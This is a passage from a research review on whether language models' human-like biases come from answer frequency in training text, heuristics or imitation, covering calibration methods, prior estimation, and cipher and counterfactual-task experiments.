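Doubling an amount generally less than doubles its value because small amounts are more common than large ones. Stewart and colleagues found that small amounts were more common in a year of payments into current accounts at a British bank. Withdrawals were even more concentrated among small amounts, so a loss of a given size ranks higher among losses than an equal gain does among gains. This would explain loss aversion without any special dislike of losing. But the explanation depends on a small difference between the two distributions,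 whose best-fitting power-law exponents are −0.96 for withdrawals and −0.93 for payments in.

Stewart and colleagues use text directly in their account of probability. In choices between gambles, people tend to act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The researchers took 71 phrases, such as "highly unlikely" and "good chance", and asked 40 people what number each suggested. They then estimated how often each phrase expresses a probability in the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words. Phrases for very low and very high probabilities were the most common, so a probability's rank among the phrases changes quickly near 0 and 1 and slowly in between. A standard formula describes the resulting curve with one parameter, β, where 1 means no distortion. The phrase counts gave a β of 0.59. Three studies of people's choices had found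 values of 0.56, 0.61 and 0.71.

This explanation avoids the circularity objection because the curve comes from text and ratings of phrases, without any data on gambles. It also combines a procedure, comparing and counting, with the frequencies that determine what a person compares, which the heuristic and frequency accounts treat separately. The options on offer also enter the sample, so the theory allows for effects of the immediate context.

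Stewart and colleagues assume that people sample memory at random, but admit that this is probably wrong, since recent and similar items are more likely to come to mind. Corpus counts are also an indirect measure of what people remember. Even so, the theory suggests how models and people could show similar biases without using the same procedure. If both learn from a world in which "impossible" and "certain" are common and intermediate phrases are rare, both could end up with distorted probabilities.

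Frequency doesn't explain every human bias. Extreme events affect decisions more strongly than moderate ones, even though moderate ones are far more common. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* gives the 2,476th time someone drove home safely as an example of a moderate event, and proposes that the availability bias may be a rational use of limited time and mental resources. This proposal explains the bias by the limits on people's thinking rather than by how common each event is.

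### Whether people depend less on frequency

McCoy and colleagues suspect that people depend less on frequency than language models do, partly because predicting words is only one of many tasks people face, though it probably plays some role in human thought. People can also hold intermediate results in working memory and reason explicitly, so someone who understands shift ciphers should handle a shift of 12 about as well as a shift of 13.

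They also cite evidence that, in at least some cases, people do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one, and process probable sentences more easily than improbable ones. The disagreement is therefore about degree, which their tests on models alone cannot settle.

The work on availability and decision by sampling doesn't settle the matter either, because its participants estimated frequencies or chose between options, with no simple rule to follow. McCoy and colleagues make their claim about tasks that have such a rule. A person could misjudge how common the letter K is and still decode a cipher perfectly by following its rule.

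To compare models with people, McCoy and colleagues recommend first working out what makes tasks hard for a model, then asking whether people share those difficulties. In much of the research on models' biases, researchers instead start with a known human error and check whether models make it.

### Where the predictions differ

The accounts predict different things about which way an error goes, whether it carries over to unfamiliar material, and what happens without the output prior. The frequency column in this table refers to the narrow account, because the broad one predicts nothing until someone names a regularity.

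| Question | Narrow frequency account | Heuristic account | Imitation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the error go if the common answer and the cue point in different directions? | To the common answer | Where the cue points | To the answer that people in the text give |
| Does the error carry over to rare content? | Only if the biased answer is still common | Yes, if the cue is still there | Only if the model has generalised from the cases it read |
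| Does the error disappear without the prior? | Yes | No | No |

Using rare numbers as anchors would help to distinguish the narrow frequency account from the heuristic account. With anchors of 47 and 83, the frequency account predicts that answers will cluster around the same common numbers whichever anchor is used, while the heuristic account predicts a shift towards each anchor. Both effects could occur together, since their contributions to the log-odds add up. For example, a model's estimate might move towards 83 and then settle on 80.

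Results on rare content are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because the frequency account also allows for more errors there. The direction of the errors is therefore better evidence than their number. If a bias carries over to invented objects and names, that is evidence against explaining it by memorised associations between particular words. But an abstract regularity, such as consistent tone, would carry over too, and then the broad frequency account and the heuristic account may describe the same thing at two levels.

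Researchers can remove the effect of the prior by offering equally common answers or by subtracting an estimate of the prior from each answer's score. If the bias remains and the estimate is sound, the narrow account cannot fully explain it. If the bias disappears, the result is less decisive, because some heuristics also depend on frequency. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people heard a list with 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other, and 80 of 99 wrongly judged that the sex with the famous names had more names on the list. Using equally famous names should remove that error, even though a heuristic produced it.

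## Tests that separate the explanations

Besides removing the output prior, researchers can test these accounts in several ways. They can count how often the answers appear in training text, change the cue while keeping the answers fixed, choose questions where the common answer differs from the one the shortcut gives, or check whether a model's wrong answers are more common in training text than the right ones.

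The table gives the predictions for all five tests. It splits the frequency account into the narrow version and a broad version that specifies a particular association in text.

| Test | Narrow frequency account | Named association in text | Heuristic account | Imitation account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count text independently | How common an answer is predicts the errors | How often the cue and the answer occur together predicts them | Neither count needs to predict them | How often text shows people making the error predicts them |
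| Change only the cue | No shift | Shift towards answers that accompany the new cue | Shift in the direction that the shortcut implies | Shift if text shows people responding to the cue |
| Remove the output prior | Bias disappears | Bias remains | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| Set the common answer against the shortcut's answer | Common answer | Answer that accompanies the cue | Shortcut's answer | Answer that people give |
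| Compare wrong and right answers | Wrong ones are usually more common | Wrong ones are more common near the cue | No general pattern | Wrong ones match human errors |

A named association and a heuristic often lead to the same prediction. When they do, the best way to tell them apart is to count how often the association appears in the training text. Even if the counts match the model's bias well, the model could still have turned the association into a general procedure.

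### Measuring frequency independently

The first test checks whether a corpus count that the researcher chose in advance predicts the model's answers better than size, length or difficulty does.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, asked GPT-3 to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 topics and found that it tended to choose topics with more common names. Every topic was equally common in the test set, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The frequency of a topic's name correlated at 0.67 with how often the model chose it. The prompt contained no worked examples, so the model could not have been copying earlier labels. However, there were only 14 names, and their frequencies came from Google's collection of scanned books instead of GPT-3's training text, which is not public.

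A poor stand-in for the training text causes different problems depending on how it is used. McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2's probabilities to predict accuracy. If GPT-2 estimates the real frequencies badly, the relation between frequency and accuracy will usually look weaker than it is, so a null result would be poor evidence against the frequency account. Studdiford and Lupyan used GPT-2 to control for common wording. Bad estimates would make that control incomplete and leave part of frequency's effect in the data, which can make other explanations look stronger than they are.

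Frequency in a large corpus can also fail to predict a model's accuracy. A shift of 13 is by far the most common shift cipher in C4, but GPT-4 decoded only about half of the messages that used it, compared with 82% for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents than C4. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in explanations of ciphers, while a shift of 13 appears mostly in online forums.

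Counts alone cannot show that frequency causes an answer, because common answers differ from rare ones in other ways. Changing the frequency gives better evidence. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers trained existing models further on 4,000 sentences that paired cues with candidate answers. One cue appeared more often with the right candidate, and another more often with a competing one. They varied the size of this imbalance in five steps, starting from the same saved model each time.

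The greater the imbalance, the more the models tended to favour the competing candidate after the cue it had appeared with. The slope was positive in all nine combinations of model and random seed, but it averaged 0.531 for Ministral and only 0.054 for Llama. This is good evidence that frequency can cause a preference, though the size of the effect depends on the model. The experiment changed how often a cue and an answer occurred together, so it supports the broad frequency account more than the narrow one. The models were also trained on these sentences after their original training, when a few thousand may have more influence than they would have had in pretraining.

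### Changing the cue and nothing else

In the second test, the researcher scores the same answers under two prompts that differ only in the cue. Comparing the scores cancels out any fixed preference for particular answers. If the scores don't change, that counts against a heuristic triggered by that cue.

Valencia-Clavijo scored every number with a percent sign after it. The sign marks where the number ends, since "1" alone could also be the start of "10" or "15". Rescaling the 101 probabilities to add up to one hides how much probability those answers had in total. If a model nearly always begins its reply with a word such as "About", the test compares answers it would rarely give. Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges that a fixed set of numbers may not represent what a model writes freely.

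The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. A model estimates a percentage after a question that asks whether the true figure is higher or lower than 10, and again after the same question with 65. The researcher compares two answers that appear in neither prompt, 70 and 40:

log-odds of 70 against 40 after the low anchor = −1.6

log-odds of 70 against 40 after the high anchor = +0.9

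shift = 0.9 − (−1.6) = 2.5

After the low anchor, 40 is about five times as probable as 70, while after the high anchor, 70 is about two and a half times as probable as 40. The odds of 40 against 70 therefore differ by a factor of about 12 between the two anchors.

Part of the shift may come from having any number in the prompt. To measure this part, the researcher replaces the comparison with an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 65", then repeats the test with 10 in place of 65. Suppose the irrelevant numbers produce a shift of 1.5. That leaves 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0 to explain, which is a factor of about 2.7 in the odds.

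The remaining 1.0 is not yet evidence of a human-like heuristic, because the model may still be taking the number in the comparison as a hint. The subtraction also assumes that the two effects add in log-odds, which may be wrong. The 1.5 could also include a heuristic, because people anchor on numbers they know are random.

A further prompt with the number blanked out would show how much each anchor contributed. If the log-odds without a number were −0.4, the low anchor would have moved them by −1.2 and the high anchor by +1.3. If they were −1.6, only the high anchor would have had an effect, which would look less like a general tendency to start from whatever number comes first.

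### Estimating the prior and removing it

The simplest way to estimate the output prior is to give the model the format of a question without its content. In their version, called contextual calibration, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt containing film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", with "N/A" in place of the next review. Since "N/A" is not a review, an unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%. With one pair of example reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

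The correction is:

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p is the list of the model's probabilities for the labels given a real review, and p_cf is the same list given the content-free input. The matrix W divides each label's probability by its content-free probability. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities without changing their order. If the model gives a review 60% for "Positive", the scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the corrected answer is "Negative". The correction lowers the log-odds of "Positive" by about 0.48 on every review.

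Contextual calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, so a roughly fixed preference for certain answers was evidently causing many errors. But the preference need not come from the training text. When a prompt showed three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 chose "Negative" for nearly 90% of new reviews. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this effect of recent labels from the model's prior preference for certain outputs, but their correction removes both because the content-free prompt includes the same examples.

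The effects that the correction removes depend on what the researcher leaves in the content-free prompt. In an anchoring test, a prompt without the anchor gives an estimate of the fixed preference. If the prompt still contains the anchor, the estimate also includes the anchor's effect, and subtracting it could remove the effect under study.

The choice of content-free text matters too. On film reviews, GPT-3's accuracy with one worked example was 66.5% before correction, 69.1% after correction with the word "the", and 79.4% after correction with "the man". A supposedly content-free text can also carry unintended information. In tasks where a model judges whether one text follows from another, *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that putting "N/A" in the prompt biased the model towards answering that the second text follows. A likely reason is that "N/A" matches "N/A", so the model's preference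 for that answer is a reasonable response to the question and therefore a poor estimate of its prior.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, approach the problem through answers with the same meaning. Asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give a high probability to "Bathtub". This leaves less for the listed option "Whirlpool bath", which is also correct. The low probability of the listed option need not reflect any mistake about baths. Holtzman and colleagues correct for it with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable an answer becomes once the question is known:

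PMI = log [P(output | input) / P(output)] = log [P(input | output) / P(input)]

The second form shows that ranking the options by PMI is the same as ranking them by likelihood. In principle, ranking this way removes the part of the score that the narrow frequency account relies on.

In practice, estimates of P(output) varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to judge fragments of documents without context. Holtzman and colleagues therefore kept a few words of context that show what kind of answer should follow:

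domain PMI = log [P(output | input) / P(output | domain words)]

In one example, the input is "The bar closed because" and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability. Domain PMI selected "it was 3 AM" because that option's probability rose more when GPT-3 was given the full input instead of only the domain word, "because".

This correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another. Many of the right answers in the second set were stock phrases, such as a standard explanation of how clouds form, so the prior was helping the model there. A change in accuracy therefore cannot show whether the prior caused a bias. Testing that requires checking whether the remaining errors still lean in the same direction.

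For some questions, researchers can remove the prior without estimating it. Holtzman and colleagues reversed cause and effect, so GPT-3 scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored words are the same, so their prior cancels. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original format, but the reversed score stayed at about −12. This method works only for questions that read naturally when reversed, and a rare phrase could still affect the score as part of the input.

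Another approach is to edit the model's internal state. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) took cases where models had chosen the wrong token and removed a component of the final state associated with token frequency. This shifted choices towards rarer tokens. Compared with a random edit of the same size, it increased the right answer's log-odds margin by 1.07 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.29 in Mistral-7B.

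However, the edit recovered the right token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for the random edit. In the Qwen3 models, it did no better than the random edit. The component may carry information other than frequency, so the edit does not cleanly remove the prior. Even so, the result shows why a prior can contribute to an error without being enough to cause it. If the evidence for the right answer is weak, a common wrong answer may lead by enough to win even without its frequency advantage.

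### Inferring the prior from many prompts

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, use many prompts to estimate the prior. They choose one candidate answer as a reference and calculate the log-odds of each other candidate against it. For every prompt, they assume:

observed log-ratio = shared prior + prompt evidence + noise

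The shared prior is the same for all prompts. The prompt evidence is the support that a particular prompt gives a candidate, and the noise is whatever the other two terms do not explain. The method finds the prior that best fits all the observations, along with a range of uncertainty. This prior summarizes how the models behave, and Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the models perform the calculation.

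The main difficulty is that the data alone cannot separate the prior from the evidence. Adding 1 to an answer's prior and subtracting 1 from its evidence in every prompt would leave the observed log-ratios unchanged. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the evidence as known. They checked the calculation on artificial data, using a prior they had chosen and evidence that favoured answers of 12 or 18. The method recovered the prior closely, while the evidence distorted a simple average of the outputs.

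To test real models for a prior preference, researchers tried to remove the evidence for any particular answer. They generated 200 random strings of letters, told the models that each had been encoded with a Caesar cipher, and asked for the shift as a number from 0 to 25. Every shift turns a random string into another random string, so no answer is better supported than any other. A model without a prior preference would give all 26 answers the same probability.

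None of the three small models did. Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B concentrated on a few answers, mostly low shifts, and the 4B model had one dominant peak. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to high shifts. All three had fairly narrow uncertainty ranges. These results show that a model can strongly prefer some answers even when the question gives it no reason to choose.

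With the evidence held constant, the method does little more than average the log-ratios. Under the assumptions of Cheng and colleagues, the best estimate of the prior is:

estimated prior = average log-ratio × m / (m + τσ²)

Here m is the number of prompts, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ controls how strongly the method pulls the estimate towards equal probabilities. The study used 200 prompts and a τ of 1, so a variance of 4, for example, would give a multiplier of 200/204, or 0.98. The narrow uncertainty ranges therefore show that the models answered consistently across random strings, but not where the preference came from.

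Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma 3 4B's peak at a shift of 3 may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses that shift. They did not compare the priors with corpus counts. In C4, a shift of 13 is much more common than a shift of 3, so counts of shift ciphers in general would not predict this peak. The phrase "Caesar cipher" in the prompt may have made 3 a more likely answer. Small numbers are also common in text about many other subjects. Asking an equally uninformative question about another subject, with the same 26 answers, would show whether the preference is for certain numbers or certain ciphers.

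The researchers also applied the method to questions about social groups that gave too little information for an answer. They sorted the options into stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown". Gemma 3 4B had similar overall bias scores for disability and religion, but it rarely chose "unknown" on disability questions and usually chose it on religion questions. When it chose another answer about religion, it picked the stereotyped option more often than the anti-stereotyped one. The method can therefore distinguish a tendency to answer without enough information from a preference for one side.

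The same words can be the stereotyped answer to one question and the anti-stereotyped answer to another, so a preference for the stereotyped category must depend on the content of the question. This makes it an association between question and answer, not an output prior in the narrow sense. An anchoring study would face a similar problem, because the evidence would have to differ between low and high anchors. Cheng and colleagues leave estimating varying evidence to future work.

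### Making the common answer and the shortcut disagree

If a model counts 29 items as 30, the error doesn't show whether the model rounded or favored a number that is common in its training text, because both would lead to 30. A better question has two likely wrong answers, one that is common in text and another that a shortcut such as rounding would produce.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes part of this design. It uses pairs of candidates in which the prompt supports one, but the other has the more frequent pairing in the training text. If a model chooses the frequent candidate, frequency has outweighed the evidence in the prompt. But if a general shortcut would lead to the same candidate, the result does not favour either explanation, so the test also needs cases where the shortcut and frequency lead to different answers.

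A small change to the counting task could separate these explanations. Suppose a researcher asks a model to count the items in a list and add seven. If the list has 29 items, the right answer is 36. A model that rounds the count to 30 before adding seven will write 37, which is not a round number. A model biased towards common answers should tend towards a number such as 35 or 40, if a corpus count confirms that these are more common than their neighbours.

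Since 37 could also come from miscounting by one, the researcher should repeat the test with 31 items, where the right answer is 38 but rounding still gives 37. If the errors from both lists cluster at 37, the model is probably rounding the count. If they cluster at 35 or 40, the frequency account explains them better. The model must answer without writing its steps, because a preference for the common number 30 could otherwise lead it to write 30 as the count and also reach 37.

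Testing the imitation account as well requires evidence about what people do. If people also answer 37, and the training text contains examples of them doing so, the result fits both imitation and a learned rounding procedure. Direct copying is less likely on an unusual task like this one, but a model may have generalised from ordinary examples of people rounding.

### Comparing wrong answers with right ones

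In the last test, the researcher checks whether each wrong answer the model gave is more common than the right answer. If the output prior causes the errors, most of the wrong answers should be more common than the right ones they replaced.

If all the right answers in a test are rare words, almost any mistake will be a more common word, so the choice of questions can by itself produce errors that favor common words. The rot-13 sentences with one unlikely word, such as "owl" in place of "own", have this weakness when considered alone. To avoid it, a researcher could encode one sentence that ends in "owl" and another that ends in "own", then check whether the model turns "owl" into "own" more often than the reverse. A tendency to confuse similar words would produce both errors about equally often.

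Another control is to list all the words that differ from the right one by one or two letters, and check whether the model's wrong answers are more common in training text than words picked at random from that list. Similarly, a model that miscounts 29 items will often answer 28 or 30 even if it has no bias toward common numbers, so the useful comparison is how often it gives each.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* reports a related check, which calculated a baseline score for each token and compared it with token frequency. In 75% to 85% of the Qwen3 models' failures, the baseline favoured the wrong token the model chose. This suggests that a general preference for some tokens contributes to the errors, although removing the component linked to frequency rarely corrected them. A bias towards common answers shows the direction of the prior's effect, but a removal test is still needed to measure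 its size.

Errors in which the model's answer is rarer than the correct one, such as GPT-4's "decryption" for "decision", count against the narrow account. Researchers should report such cases as a share of all errors, because a few examples in either direction are weak evidence.

### Confounds that affect all five tests

When a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, its accuracy has little room to vary. GPT-3.5 encoded almost no messages correctly with a shift of 13 or 2, so the lack of a significant difference between the two shifts was not evidence that task frequency had no effect. The same problem arises when accuracy is near 100%, because even a real effect on the log-odds of success barely changes accuracy.

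Measuring log-odds instead of accuracy can reveal a shift that does not change the model's final choice. This does not help if the model has misunderstood the task, so finding no shift is informative only with a comprehension check, such as an easier question of the same kind.

Number frequency is difficult to separate from size and roundness. When GPT-4 counted letters, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the frequency of the correct number and 0.76 with that number's size. Both had significant effects in a regression that included them together. When GPT-4 counted words, only frequency had a significant effect. Size can matter on its own in one task and not in a very similar one, so researchers need to control for it each time. Matching numbers by size doesn't control for roundness, which requires a test like the one that adds seven.

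Post-training can also change a model's preferences without any change in the pretraining text. The three models in the random-cipher experiment were all instruction-tuned, so their uneven priors may come partly from that tuning. Running the same test on the base versions would show which preferences pretraining had already produced, provided that those models interpreted the question correctly.

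## Rare task variants, and what reasoning training changes

A model that has learned the method for a familiar task should do about as well on a rare variant of it. A lower score on the variant may mean that what the model learned works properly only on the familiar version, or that the variant is harder. The frequency account predicts a gap even when the two versions are equally hard, because the model has had less practice with the rare one.

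### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy and colleagues tested this prediction with pairs of tasks. Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "main" becomes "ainmay". The researchers invented Boar Etruscan, which works the same way but adds "uv" ("ainmuv"). They also paired (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, with (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use.

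| Common version | Rare version | Why the first is more common | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Decoding a shift of 12 | Over 100 times as common in internet text | About 50% | Below 3% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Translating into Boar Etruscan | Boar Etruscan is an invention | 39% | 13% |
| Joining the first letters of words | Joining the second letters | People form acronyms from first letters | 76% | 3% |
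| Calculating (9/5)x + 32 | Calculating (7/5)x + 31 | Web pages often give temperatures in both units | 33% | 0% |
| Sorting words alphabetically | Sorting them in reverse | About 150 times as common in C4 | 80% | 32% |

The other models showed similar gaps, except where they failed at both versions. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy was still highest for a shift of 13.

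The gap also grows with the difference in frequency. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate into the four versions of Pig Latin that occur in C4 and The Pile, its accuracy ranged from 23% to 42% and was higher for the more common versions. Frequency had no significant effect on translation back into English, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

Sorting numbers is a useful control because C4 mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. The frequency account therefore predicts similar accuracy on both, and GPT-4 scored 80% on descending and 82% on ascending order. This suggests that reversing a sort isn't hard when both directions are common.

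### Checking that the model understood the new rule

A model could also fail a variant because it overlooked the change. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They changed a rule in each of 11 tasks, for example by asking for addition in base 9, where 10 comes straight after 8. They call the changed versions counterfactual tasks. With each one, they included a much easier question that a model can answer only if it has understood the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given number.

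These are some of GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out the result of a Python program | Lists start at item 1 instead of item 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
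| Finding the third card in the game SET | The numbers on the cards must be mixed | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 usually understood the new rule but often failed to apply it. It still beat chance on most tasks, so some of its ability carried over to the changed versions. In chess it barely beat chance, which was 50% because half the openings were legal.

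The check matters more for weaker models. GPT-3.5 fell from 54.0% to 10.6% on the Python task, but it passed only 25.9% of the checks on the changed rule. It may have kept interpreting the programs as ordinary Python, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it can reason under a different rule.

Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt restored some of the lost accuracy, raising GPT-4's score from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and to 99.9% in base 8. GPT-4 evidently already had most of the ability needed to add in other bases, but a description of the rule did not reliably elicit it.

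### When the variant may be harder in itself

A comprehension check doesn't show that two versions of a task are equally difficult. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, addition in base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums are longer on average in base 9 than in base 10. Naming a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key may take two steps, recalling the note in the usual key and then transposing it.

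The objection applies to some of the other pairs too. In SET, two cards normally determine the third, but under the changed rule the third card's number can take either of two values, so the player has more possibilities to check. Joining second letters may also be harder than joining first letters, because the model has to find a position inside each word. GPT-4 can spell nearly any word when it writes out the letters, but in this task it had to give the acronym straight away.

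Even shifts of 13 and 12 are not perfectly matched. Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes shifts letters in the wrong direction. This gives a wrong answer for a shift of 12 but not for 13, because moving 13 places in either direction around a 26-letter alphabet leads to the same letter. Some of the advantage of 13 could therefore come from this symmetry.

That cannot explain the results for the smallest shifts. GPT-4 decoded most messages with a shift of 1 or 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. If difficulty grew with the size of the shift, accuracy at 2 would fall between accuracy at 1 and at 3, and shifting in the wrong direction gives a wrong answer for all three. But shifts of 1 and 3 are much more common in text than a shift of 2. This is the best evidence in the cipher experiments that frequency matters apart from difficulty.

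Arithmetic in different bases offers a similar comparison. Bases 8 and 16 are more common than 9 and 11 because programmers use them, and GPT-4 did better in the common bases: it scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9, and 74.0% in base 16 and 56.5% in base 11. The order was the same when it answered without writing out steps. Longer sums don't explain the low score in base 9, since they should make base 8 harder still. Needing digits beyond 0–9 doesn't explain the gap between bases 11 and 16 either, since base 11 needs only one and base 16 needs six, which should make it much harder.

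The objection is also fairly weak for Boar Etruscan, because it involves the same operations as Pig Latin. Its words might split into more tokens or be less probable under the model, but the difference in translating from English remained significant after McCoy and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens and for probability under GPT-2. The two linear functions are equally simple to calculate, but a model may have memorised some temperature conversions. That would still be an effect of frequency, but it would come from how often particular pairs of numbers appear in the training text rather than from practice with the method.

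Sorting is harder to judge. People find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards largely because they learn it forwards. If a task is hard only for lack of practice, the frequency explanation already covers its difficulty. The objection is stronger when we can identify an extra operation that the task requires, as we can for SET.

### Which way the errors go

Task frequency can explain why a model makes more errors on a rare variant, but errors only show a bias if they tend to go in one direction. The drawing task in *Reasoning or Reciting?* provides some evidence that they do. Wu and colleagues asked models to write code that draws an object upside down or on its side. GPT-4 sometimes drew a house or a penguin the usual way up, even though it had followed the instruction in the comprehension check.

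For objects that have a usual way up, people judged 93.1% of GPT-4's ordinary drawings correct, but only 21.3% of those in which it was meant to turn the object on its side. For objects with no usual way up, the share fell only from 76.2% to 69.8%. The scoring accounts for part of this difference, because drawings in the second group could not be marked wrong for orientation. The small drop in that group suggests that most failures in the first group were failures to turn the object.

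An upright house has more than one possible explanation. Code for upright houses is presumably more common, so the output prior favours it. The model may also have a general tendency to do the usual version of a task when the instructions differ slightly, which would be closer to a heuristic. Asking the model to draw objects that usually appear upside down, such as sleeping bats, the right way up would help to separate these explanations.

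The logic task shows a more familiar bias, belief bias. Wu and colleagues asked each model whether it believed the premises and conclusions of the original problems. All four models were more accurate when the right answer agreed with the model's belief about the conclusion. A frequency account can explain this if true statements are more common in text than false ones. But judging an argument by its conclusion is also a standard example of a shortcut, and the regression does not show whether frequency or the shortcut produced the errors.

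These results do not show that people would do better. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people might also do worse on unfamiliar versions under time pressure but could apply the new rule if they had time to think and revise.

### Writing out the steps

If rare variants are difficult because the likelihood is noisy, anything that strengthens the evidence for the right answer should reduce the gap between rare and common variants. Writing out the steps does this for shift ciphers. Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all 25 shifts. Without written steps, it decoded nothing for most shifts, but decoding letter by letter raised its average accuracy to 32%.

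Accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13, although this shift needs the most counting. A model can decode a shift of 25 by moving each letter one place forward, so the number of places it has to count is the smaller of the shift and 26 minus the shift, which is greatest at 13. In a regression, this number, the frequency of each shift in C4 and the probability of the answer each had a significant effect, but the probability of the encoded text did not.

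The steps also make it possible to see where the output prior enters. After decoding each letter, GPT-4 had only to join the letters together. In an example that Prabhakar and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, a model writes S, T, A and Z in its steps and then gives "STAY" as its answer. They compared GPT-4's steps with its final answers on 100 common words and 100 nonsense strings for each of two shifts:

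| | Shift of 4, common words | Shift of 4, nonsense | Shift of 13, common words | Shift of 13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All letters right, answer right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| All letters right, answer wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Some letters wrong, answer right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Some letters wrong, answer wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |

With a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote every letter correctly for 21 nonsense strings but then gave the wrong final answer for 14 of them. For common words, it gave the wrong answer in 7 of 26 such cases. GPT-4 also turned wrong letters into the right answer 34 times when the answer was a common word, but only once when it was nonsense. A preference for probable words would have both effects. However, the counts don't show whether the wrong answers were common words, so some may be mistakes in joining the letters of an unfamiliar string.

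GPT-4 made corrections more often when the shift was 13. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it then had two ways to get the answer, from the letters it had written and directly from the encoded word, using what it had memorized in training. With a shift of 4, it may have had only the letters.

The benefit of working in steps depended on the model writing out each letter. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell to roughly the level without steps. In Bayesian terms, each written letter becomes part of the input and adds evidence for the right word, while an asterisk adds none.

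Writing out the steps reduces some gaps more than others. In their preprint, McCoy and colleagues found that when GPT-4 wrote out each letter, it no longer decoded a shift of 13 significantly better than a shift of 2, but the difference between 13 and 12 remained significant. This fits the regression, because a shift of 2 needs little counting and so gains most from working one letter at a time, while a shift of 12 still leaves much room for error within each step.

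### Training a model to reason

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to work through problems in a chain of thought before answering. McCoy and colleagues tested an early version, o1-preview, on five of the paired common and rare tasks: ciphers, Pig Latin, acronyms, linear functions and sorting. Earlier models had large gaps on at least some of these pairs, but o1-preview scored about the same on both versions of each task. It formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from first letters and 99.9% from second letters.

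Scores this high could easily hide an effect of task frequency, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. It did substantially better at sorting these lists in alphabetical order than in reverse. For ciphers, they used messages with less probable answers. The model had done about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 on ordinary sentences, but it did better with 13 on medium- and low-probability ones.

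OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reports how many tokens it contains, which provides another measure of difficulty. The model used far more of these "thinking tokens" for a shift of 12 than for 13, and for second letters than for first letters, even though its accuracy was nearly identical between versions. The rare versions of these tasks evidently took more work. The effect did not extend to Pig Latin, linear functions or sorting, where the two versions took about the same number of tokens.

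The output prior still affected performance, and did so more consistently. On ciphers, Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal, o1 was more accurate when the right answer was probable, and it tended to use fewer tokens to reach it. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because the model favours probable text as it writes each step, or because it favours lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations because o1's reasoning steps are hidden.

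### Later cipher tests

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, used ciphers to test whether models can apply a rule to text they cannot have memorised. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's reasoning training, 25 texts in ordinary English and 25 made of random nonsense words. With a simple request and no examples, its results were:

| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
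|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding into English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding into nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

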